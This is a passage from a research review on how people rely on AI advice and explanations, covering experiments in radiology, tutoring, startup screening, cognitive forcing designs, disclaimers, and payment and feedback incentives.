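Other experiments suggest that explanations can help specialists, though not consistently. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations with the AI's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only predictions (95% interval for the gain, 1.1 to 8.3 points). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased cases and the share of healthy cases that people identify correctly.

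Both groups had the same average disease detection rate, 90.4%. If this is the first of the two rates, the second must have risen from about 68% to 77%, which would mean that the radiologists with explanations found no more lesions but raised fewer false alarms. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show whether the radiologists rejected more of its mistakes or accepted more of its correct answers.

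The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less encouraging experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when an explanation also highlighted parts of the scan. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant. The doctors went through all three conditions in that order, so they had seen the AI's prediction before the explanation and may have had little reason to change their minds. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

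Specialists may also pay little attention to the AI's reasons when they agree with its answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features clinicians gave as reasons for their own diagnoses with those an AI gave. When the diagnoses matched, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more if its reasons were similar to theirs (a correlation of 0.087 across 871 images). The study measured trust rather than acceptance, and it did not vary the quality of the reasons. But the result fits Spillner and colleagues' finding that people spent less time on an AI's advice when it confirmed their own answer.

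Language models can explain their advice to doctors in writing instead of highlighting parts of an image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested several formats for these explanations with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026). According to HealthManagement.org's article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them rely on the model more appropriately. A differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

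This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect a list of alternatives to make people more cautious. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they read arguments for and against each answer. But doctors use differential diagnoses all the time, and the familiar format may have made the model seem competent. The step-by-step version may also have been easier to check, because a radiologist can compare each claim with the image.

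### Bird identification and wrong explanations

None of the experiments that compared radiologists with other physicians gave both groups good and bad explanations for the same diagnosis. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues did vary the explanations in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), in which people with different levels of expertise identified birds with help from an AI. Baer and colleagues report that some explanations were correct and others were deliberately wrong or misleading descriptions that did not fit the picture. Wrong explanations made people's classifications less accurate, particularly among non-experts.

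Expertise seems to protect people from bad explanations as well as wrong answers. Anyone can see the mistake when an explanation describes a bird's straight beak as curved, but only someone who knows the species can tell that a certain wing pattern doesn't identify it.

Baer and colleagues also describe a follow-up experiment on architectural styles with written explanations. Wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy while they worked with the AI and left them less able to do the task alone afterwards. People who don't know a subject may learn false rules from an AI's explanations, which would make its later mistakes even harder to recognise.

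Familiarity with the material can also change how people respond to the same kind of explanation. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people an AI's right and wrong classifications of handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Some were the familiar digits 0 to 9, and others were in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the system's output. The experiment varied whether the classifications were correct and whether the digits were familiar, but not the quality of the explanations. The results concern people's understanding and ratings rather than their acceptance.

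### Tutors who trusted the AI less

Professional experience does not always make someone better at a task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and recognises effort, so "good job" would not count. Everyone first completed a short training module on effective praise.

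Participants judged 20 responses in each of five formats: without AI, with a label from GPT-4, and with the label plus written reasoning, highlighting or both. The AI was right 80% of the time. The experiment varied the type of explanation and whether the AI was right, but did not compare good and bad explanations of the same label.

Because there were only two possible answers, the error rates in the paper also give the acceptance rates. The first row shows how often people working alone happened to give the same answer as the AI:

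| | Tutors, right answers | Tutors, wrong answers | Online workers, right answers | Online workers, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 74.9% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| **Label only** | 79.4% | 66.0% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| **Written reasoning** | 84.4% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| **Highlighting** | 79.8% | 65.4% | 90.1% | 79.2% |
| **Both** | 84.0% | 71.8% | 91.7% | 83.9% |

With only the label, tutors accepted fewer wrong answers than online workers, but also fewer right ones. Their discrimination was 13.4 points, compared with 11.1 for the online workers. The tutors differed mainly in being more reluctant to follow the AI, whereas the radiologists in the first X-ray experiment accepted more right advice and less wrong advice than the other physicians.

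Without AI, tutors were right 69.6% of the time and online workers 71.4%. The difference was not significant, so the tutors had no measurable expertise in this task, although Chen and colleagues describe them as experts who lost the benefit of correct suggestions by overriding them. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Their reluctance to accept suggestions may have come from confidence in their training, their age or another difference between the groups.

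Whether this reluctance lowers accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With the label only, tutors judged 70.3% of responses correctly and online workers 74.2%. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right half the time, the tutors would be slightly ahead, at 56.7% compared with 55.6%. The two groups would do equally well with an AI that was right about 57% of the time.

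Written reasoning made people in both groups more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and both effects were significant across the whole sample (*p* = 0.004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on acceptance of right or wrong answers. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, but both made people take longer. Tutors averaged 5.9 seconds per response with only the label and 10.3 seconds with written reasoning.

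### Knowing the task and knowing AI

There is considerably better evidence that knowledge of the task helps people reject wrong answers than that knowledge of AI does. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses. Doctors' knowledge of AI did not significantly predict their accuracy in either group, or their susceptibility to wrong advice.

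In the 2023 experiment, doctors who said they knew more about AI made more accurate diagnoses. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 1.34 times the odds of a correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.01 to 1.77). Since all the advice was correct, this means only that they agreed with it more often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect radiologists' higher ratings of their own AI knowledge, but their model already adjusted for whether someone was a radiologist. People who know more about AI may be more willing to follow it, which would improve their accuracy here but reduce it when the advice is wrong.

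Both experiments measured AI knowledge by asking doctors to rate their own. These ratings may reflect enthusiasm or confidence as much as knowledge. They also don't distinguish a doctor who knows how neural networks work from one who has used a particular diagnostic tool for years and knows which conditions it tends to miss.

Understanding AI doesn't enable people to judge whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, but it may keep them from mistaking a fluent rationale for a record of the model's reasoning, as some participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study did.

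Clinicians using Jabbour and colleagues' biased model had to understand the highlighting as well as the disease. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing doctors test cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. Knowing where that particular system fails may help doctors more when making a diagnosis than general knowledge of AI.

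## Evaluators screening early-stage innovations with AI rationales

People who choose which new projects to support have no correct answer to aim for, unlike doctors reading a chest X-ray, and they may not learn for years whether they chose well. This makes it hard for them to establish that an AI is wrong when it recommends turning a project down and gives a reason.

In a 2024 draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied screening decisions at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology organisation that connects startups working on social problems with funding. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real proposals. The researchers have since revised the paper and now view the AI rationales much less favourably.

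### The screening task

Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge attracted 531 proposals. Solve's staff usually reject about half of all entries before outside judges see the rest. They go through five questions in order and reject a proposal as soon as it fails one:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the project have at least a prototype?
3. Does it address the challenge?
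4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

Staff told Lane and colleagues that they answer questions 1 and 5 by opinion or gut instinct, and the other three by looking at facts. The researchers therefore call questions 1 and 5 subjective and the others objective.

The researchers picked 48 proposals at random and had GPT-4 assess each one on all five criteria, guided by examples from the previous year's decisions. For each criterion, the model gave a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet it. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% on each criterion, so the AI recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28. The model generated its rationales before the percentages, so they were not post-hoc, but Lane and colleagues warn that they are plausible text and not a record of how the model decided.

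Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions: without AI advice ("human-only"), with the AI's recommendations only, or with recommendations and a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. They had two and a half minutes per proposal. Everyone could read the full application and an AI-generated summary of it, so even evaluators in the human-only condition had some help from AI.

The experiment varied whether evaluators saw recommendations and rationales. It did not vary the quality of the rationales, and nobody planted wrong recommendations.

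### How often evaluators followed the AI

The table shows how often evaluators made the decision the AI recommended. Evaluators in the first column did not see the recommendation, so their agreement with it was coincidental. The figures for the two kinds of rejection are derived from the draft's regression estimates.

| AI's recommendation | No advice | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
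| **Pass** | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| **Reject on an objective criterion** | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| **Reject on a subjective criterion** | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| **All recommendations** | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding a rationale raised overall agreement by only about two points. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), emphasises a 19-point rise, but that figure compares people who had AI advice with people who had none.

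The rationale clearly changed agreement only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, raising it by about 12 points (*p* = 0.006). When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, agreement was about three points lower with a rationale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.689).

### Checking a reason against the proposal

Suppose the AI recommends rejecting a proposal for a clinic-booking app because the app has no prototype. An evaluator can check whether the proposal mentions a working version or a trial with patients. If it describes a trial in two clinics, the AI's reason is wrong, and the evaluator can ignore the recommendation.

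Now suppose the AI rejects the same proposal because its growth plan is too vague to deserve a reviewer's time. The evaluator can check whether the application contains a growth plan, and perhaps whether the plan includes numbers, but can't tell from the application how much detail is enough or whether a clever idea makes up for a vague plan. The evaluator can therefore check the fact behind the AI's reason, but not the AI's judgement of how much that fact matters.

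Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability predicts that a rationale will be more useful in the first case. The cost-benefit account from the maze experiments also predicts that people with two and a half minutes per proposal will not spend long trying to check a rationale in the second case. The five rationales total about 1,000 words, so reading them all would leave little time for the application itself.

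The results fit this account but don't establish it. The researchers did not choose at random which proposals the AI rejected on subjective grounds, so those proposals may have differed in other ways. Evaluators without advice also agreed with only 24% of the subjective rejections, compared with 59% of the objective ones, so there were more evaluators whom a persuasive text could sway.

The subjective and objective criteria are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Question 1, on whether an application is complete, counts as subjective, although anyone can see that a section is missing. Whether a project "addresses the challenge" (question 3) counts as objective, but the answer depends on how broadly someone reads the challenge. Evaluators without advice rejected only 59% of the proposals that the AI rejected on supposedly factual grounds, so the facts can't have been obvious.

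### What counted as a correct decision

The main results in the 2024 draft concern agreement, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues compared evaluators' decisions with outside judges' ratings of the proposals. Evaluators who saw only recommendations selected better proposals than either those who received no advice or those who also saw rationales.

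That finding received little attention at first. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the draft, calls the version with rationales "particularly effective", largely because evaluators followed it more often. By 2025, the researchers had dropped "advantage" from the paper's title and presented evaluators' greater agreement with the AI as a threat to human oversight.

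The latest version, which drew press coverage in August and September 2026, focuses on decision quality. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a decision counted as correct if it matched that of four human experts. Rejecting a proposal the experts would have advanced was a false negative, and advancing one they would have rejected was a false positive.

The versions agree that rationales did not improve decisions beyond what bare recommendations achieved. They differ on whether people with rationales did better than people without any advice:

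| Version | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | Better than no advice | Worse than a bare recommendation |
| **2025** | Better than no advice | Better than no advice, but no better than a bare recommendation |
| **2026** | Better than no advice | No improvement |

The data come from the same experiment, so a conclusion that changes with how researchers score quality is not very secure. It is less certain that rationales do harm, compared with no advice, than that they fail to help.

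### Productive overrides

Lane and colleagues say an evaluator makes a productive override when they recognise that a recommendation is wrong and decide against it. Evaluators who overrely on recommendations therefore make fewer productive overrides.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the researchers found rationales suppress these overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Both Wright and Okoone report that evaluators with rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, which reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. Neither gives a rate for any condition, so the size of the effect is unclear from their accounts.

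People could produce this pattern without checking any less carefully. Suppose a rationale makes them accept 12 more of every 100 subjective rejections, whether the rejections are right or wrong. If the experts agree with half of the AI's rejections, those 12 add six correct decisions and six mistakes, and overall quality stays the same. If the experts agree with fewer than half, quality falls.

Recommendations without rationales could still help under these conditions, because they also raised agreement with objective rejections and with recommendations to pass. Adding rationales mainly increased agreement with subjective rejections, which may have been the AI's least reliable advice. Only separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect rejections would show whether rationales made people worse at spotting errors.

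In the 2025 version, evaluators followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that people treated a coherent story as a sign of a sound decision. That tendency would resemble the reaction to contradictions in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment. But a hopeless proposal is easier to criticise consistently than a mixed one, so coherence may have been a reasonable sign of a sound decision in some cases.

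### Experienced evaluators and students

The researchers classed 72 of the 228 evaluators as experts. These were 20 members of Solve's staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. Wright and Okoone both describe all 228 as experienced, which overstates how far the results apply to professionals.

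Lane and colleagues found that AI advice changed experts' and non-experts' overall pass rates by similar amounts. There was also no significant difference between the groups on either kind of criterion when the AI recommended rejection. When it recommended passing a proposal, advice with rationales mainly affected the non-experts.

This comparison measures only how far AI advice moved each group, not whether Solve's experts were better at telling right advice from wrong, as radiologists were. "Experts" were also defined as people affiliated with Solve, and a staff member may know what Solve looks for but little about diagnosing malaria in a remote clinic.

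### What mouse clicks reveal about checking

Lane and colleagues counted how often all evaluators except the 20 staff members clicked while looking at each proposal. They treated more clicks as deeper engagement.

When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who saw its rationales were more likely to overrule it if they clicked more. Each roughly 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the same increase among people without advice. The estimate for evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation was also positive, but smaller and not statistically significant.

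When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, extra clicks were associated with more agreement among evaluators who saw recommendations without rationales, with 19% lower odds of passing the proposal on the same comparison. Lane and colleagues suggest that these evaluators searched the proposal for the AI's reason for rejecting it, while those given rationales already had a reason and felt less need to look.

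This is possible, but clicks are a rough measure of checking because they include everything a person did on the page. Lane and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who already disagrees with the AI may look for material to justify overruling it. The analysis counts all overrides, whether or not the AI was wrong, so it does not show that people who clicked more made better decisions.

The draft distinguishes knowledge of the field from "AI interaction expertise", the ability to question AI advice and use it well. The experiment did not test this ability, and the clicks alone are weak evidence for it.

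### Is more agreement a fault without a right answer?

Calling an override productive assumes that the recommendation was wrong. For a subjective criterion, "wrong" means only that the recommendation differed from what the four experts thought, and experts differ among themselves. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), several experts score business ideas on a shared rubric, but they apply different standards and do not fully agree. An expert may also disagree with their own earlier ratings. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) questions the common assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas are a fixed standard.

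The extra agreement may also have benefits. Evaluators without advice passed 68% of the proposals, although Solve normally needs to reject about half. The pass rate fell to 62% with bare recommendations and 57% with rationales, closer to the rate Solve needs. Staff said in interviews that they tend to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Applicants may be better off with one consistent standard than with a reader who happens to be lenient or strict.

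But the AI's standard depended partly on the 75% pass mark, which Lane and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. A higher mark would have led to more rejections, each with a fluent rationale, and evaluators might well have followed many of those too. So agreement with the AI reflects where someone set the mark. Solve could also have become stricter by simply telling its evaluators to pass fewer proposals.

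Agreement also has a drawback when an organisation relies on independent opinions. Two people normally screen each Solve proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If every proposal had the average rejection rate in the first table, and the two people decided independently, both would reject a proposal that the AI had turned down on subjective grounds about 6% of the time without advice, 19% with bare recommendations and 31% with rationales. When both had read the same rationale, they would seem to confirm each other's judgement, and they would not have the discussion that might have saved the proposal.

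The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences at this stage. If a weak proposal gets through, outside judges spend some time on it but can still reject it, whereas nobody looks again at a good proposal that fails. In the 2025 version, the researchers cautiously report signs that rationales led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. That would be a serious loss for an organisation looking for unusual ideas, even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

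To test whether a rationale informs evaluators or merely persuades them, researchers could have the AI write a case for passing and a case for rejecting each proposal, then show each evaluator one of the two at random. If evaluators followed both equally often, their agreement with the AI would be little evidence of the proposals' quality. The test doesn't require researchers to decide which proposals are good.

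## Experiments that try to make people think before accepting

Lane and colleagues suspected that evaluators who already had a reason from the AI felt less need to look for one in the proposal. One possible remedy is to keep the explanation unchanged but change when or how people see it, so that they have to think first. Medicine already uses such measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. A checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative can interrupt a doctor's first impression.

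In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. If so, even a good explanation will do little unless something gets people to study it.

### Three ways to interrupt a quick decision

The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten options.

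A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. It chose the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked the one with the second most. A participant who compared the AI's list with the picture could therefore notice, for example, that the rice was missing from the list.

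Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs:

- **On demand.** Participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** Participants made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their minds.
- **Wait.** Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

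The experiment compared the forcing designs with a condition without AI and with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The experiment varied whether the AI was right and when people saw its advice, but not the quality of the explanation. All the designs with AI included explanations, so it is unclear whether forcing would work as well with a suggestion alone.

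The table shows which ingredient people removed when the AI was wrong:

| | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's wrong choice** | 64% | 48% |
| **The right ingredient** | 8% | 27% |
| **Another wrong ingredient** | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (*p* = 0.003), and the share of other mistakes hardly changed. So people who stopped following the AI seem mostly to have found the right ingredient, as expected if they had looked at the picture more carefully. But people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

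The benefit was smaller for the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement. Participants followed the AI's wrong advice on both choices 30% of the time with ordinary explanations and 26% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. They got both choices right 3% of the time with ordinary explanations, 9% with forcing and 18% without AI. People had less to check the second choice against, because a picture shows whether a meal contains rice but not which replacement has the most similar flavour.

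Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues don't report the result for right suggestions separately, but because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people followed about 72% of the right ones with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions therefore rose from about 8 points to about 19. But right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so following slightly fewer of them cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong ones. The five-point drop for right suggestions could be due to chance.

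The results of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether an enforced wait works better than asking people to answer first.

### What participants thought of the designs

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the average ratings give this only limited support. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64, a significant difference). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant, and they found the task about equally difficult with both.

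The rest of the evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who liked or trusted their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. This may show that effective designs are unpleasant, or only that trusting people follow an AI more often, whatever the design.

To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two equal groups by their need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. With forcing, overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group, but only the drop in the high group was significant. On the full decision, the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. They conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and those who don't.

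This is possible, but the two groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both gains were significant. The paper doesn't report a test of whether forcing helped one group more than the other. The high group also had more room to reduce its overreliance, because with ordinary explanations its members had followed the AI's wrong choice much more often, while people in the low group had more often made some other mistake.

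### Fewer wrong answers accepted, more right ones rejected

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether similar measures work with advice from a language model. Their 400 online participants each answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o with an explanation, and answered again. The control group got the advice unchanged. For the others, the researchers altered it in one of three ways:

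- **Disclaimer.** A sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting.** Red and pink marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Hidden answer.** The advice gave the argument or calculation but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

The experiment varied whether the advice was good and how it was presented, but it did not pair good and bad explanations with the same answer. All participants answered alone first, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, so the results show what the other measures add to answering alone first.

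The table covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as good if moving towards it would improve the estimate, and any move towards it counts as following it. The figures follow from the rates in the paper:

| | Bad advice followed | Good advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law questions: unchanged advice** | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
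| **Law questions: disclaimer** | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| **Law questions: highlighting** | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| **Law questions: hidden answer** | 37% | 42% | 21 points |
| **Jars: unchanged advice** | 85% | 9% | 6 points |
| **Jars: disclaimer** | 78% | 9% | 13 points |
| **Jars: highlighting** | 77% | 7% | 16 points |
| **Jars: hidden answer** | 57% | 33% | 10 points |

The hidden answer had the most striking effect on the jar estimates. It cut overreliance (following bad advice) from 85% to 57%, but raised underreliance (rejecting good advice) from 9% to 33%. Both changes were significant.

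When good and bad advice are equally common, hiding the answer slightly raises the share of correct decisions about the advice, from 53% to 55%. If 90% of the advice were good and people behaved the same way, it would lower that share from about 83% to 65%. Hiding the answer helps only if less than about 54% of the advice is good.

The result looks even worse if following advice is defined as moving more than halfway towards it. By that definition, people with unchanged advice followed 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad. People with hidden answers followed 45% of each, so they no longer distinguished between the two. Bo and colleagues suggest that people felt the final calculation wasn't worth the effort. This fits the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments, because a measure meant to encourage thinking can also increase the effort needed to use good advice.

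On the law questions, only the disclaimer improved decisions about both good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). This may be a chance result, because it was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons and there were only two law questions. The disclaimer had no clear benefit on the jar questions.

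It is also unclear what participants did in response to the disclaimer. The researchers asked them not to consult other sources, so participants could check the advice only by thinking about it again. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a permanent warning over time. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings have weak and mixed effects.

None of the measures significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task, even when they made people take longer. People spent the most extra time on the hidden answers, nearly twice as long relative to their first answer on the jars. The disclaimer added hardly any time.

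### Showing how likely each answer is

An interface can also show people which answers deserve more thought. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers. In the paper's experiment on law school questions, a language model's explanations helped people considerably, but the results differed for visual puzzles.

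In these puzzles, people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece from eight options. The researchers assigned 100 students to five groups of 20, and each student solved ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. The experiment varied the kind of support and whether the AI was right, but not how good the explanations were.

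Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, which is how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, there were 13 recoveries out of 80 (16.2%) with written explanations and 30 out of 80 (37.5%) with probabilities.

The August 2026 revision of the paper, which has a new title, reports no significant difference in recovery across the four groups with AI (*p* = 0.055), although the gap looks large. Overall accuracy was also similar across these groups, at 53.5% to 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people working alone. The results suggest that probabilities may help people recover from errors, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

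Even a reliable difference would have been hard to attribute to the form of support. The explanations and the answers they supported came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a model trained on this type of puzzle. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's. Unlike the explanations, the probabilities also showed people the AI's second choice. Anyone who doubted the first choice could pick the second, so recovery could rise without anyone studying the puzzle more carefully.

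On the law questions, the order was reversed. People recovered from 47.5% of the errors when they saw a language model's explanations and 35.0% when they saw probabilities. The probabilities were less informative there because the model was often almost certain of its wrong answers. The difference in accuracy between these groups was significant, but the evidence on recovery is less clear because the paper gives exactly the same test statistics for both, which suggests a copying error.

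Another of the paper's experiments separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

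Answering first gave people their own opinion, but it didn't ensure that they stuck with the right answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. Cohen and colleagues note that resisting the AI's answer helps when the AI is wrong but does harm when it is right.

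### Payment and feedback

Losing money for a mistake, or finding out when they were wrong, can also give people a reason to think harder. Two recent sets of experiments tested this with chatbots. Both are more about advice than explanations, because neither compared answers with reasons to answers without them.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used problems where a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In one well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short rationale.

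Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answers that people tend to think of themselves. People without it got 45.8% of the problems right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer might have given it anyway. Overall accuracy is a better guide to the harm. It fell to 31.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, including problems where people didn't consult it, and rose to 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right.

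People with access to the chatbot were more confident (77.0%) than those without it (65.3%). People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, consulted it less and did better when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it. This suggests that they may avoid its errors mainly by consulting it less.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they had been right. Wrong chatbot answers still reduced their accuracy. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't separate their effects or meet Berger and colleagues' call for studies that vary feedback alone.

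Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested the effect of payment separately in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

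In two of these experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. With money at stake, they asked about 4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 times instead of 5.3 in the other. Their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. They may simply have avoided some bad advice by asking less.

The last experiment, with 853 people, removed that option by showing the AI's answer automatically:

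| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Right** | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| **Wrong** | 38% | 34% | 92% | 79% |

Financial incentives doubled accuracy among people who saw the AI's answer, so some of them must have rejected its advice. But they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, people should decline to answer if they think they are more likely to be wrong than right. People who saw the AI's answer lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without AI.

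Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong so that following it couldn't be considered sensible. As a result, their experiments can't measure underreliance, and anything that makes people ignore the AI will look like an improvement. The X-ray experiment with only correct advice had the opposite problem, because anything that made doctors follow the AI looked like an improvement. The larger bonus in the maze studies also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but these results don't show whether people who are paid for accuracy become better at telling good advice from bad.

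### Better judgement or more caution

If a measure only makes people warier, they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Hiding answers had this effect on the jar estimates. Highlighting came close to it on the law questions, reducing acceptance of bad advice by 18 points and of good advice by 14. In the meal experiment, by contrast, the forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points and of right ones by only about 5.

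A likely reason is that people who stopped to think about a meal could find the AI's mistake by looking at the picture, without knowing how the AI worked or doing a long calculation. Looking longer at a photograph of a jar doesn't reveal the right number of beans, because many of them are out of sight. Thinking longer about a film question also didn't help anyone who didn't remember the detail, and the best response was often to decline to answer.

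This can't explain everything, because highlighting barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on law questions, where they can in principle check an argument by reading the question again. The words a model is uncertain about may be a poor guide to where its argument fails. A word can have low probability because the model had several equally good ways to phrase the same point, and a reader who takes the highlighting as a sign of error will then look in the wrong place. A prompt to think probably helps only if it directs attention to something that differs between right and wrong answers.

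Extra caution can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. The same was true of the two-sided explanations of exam problems. If the AI is accurate and the two errors are about equally bad, extra caution usually does more harm than good. Making people stop before every answer also takes their time in the many cases where the AI has made no mistake.

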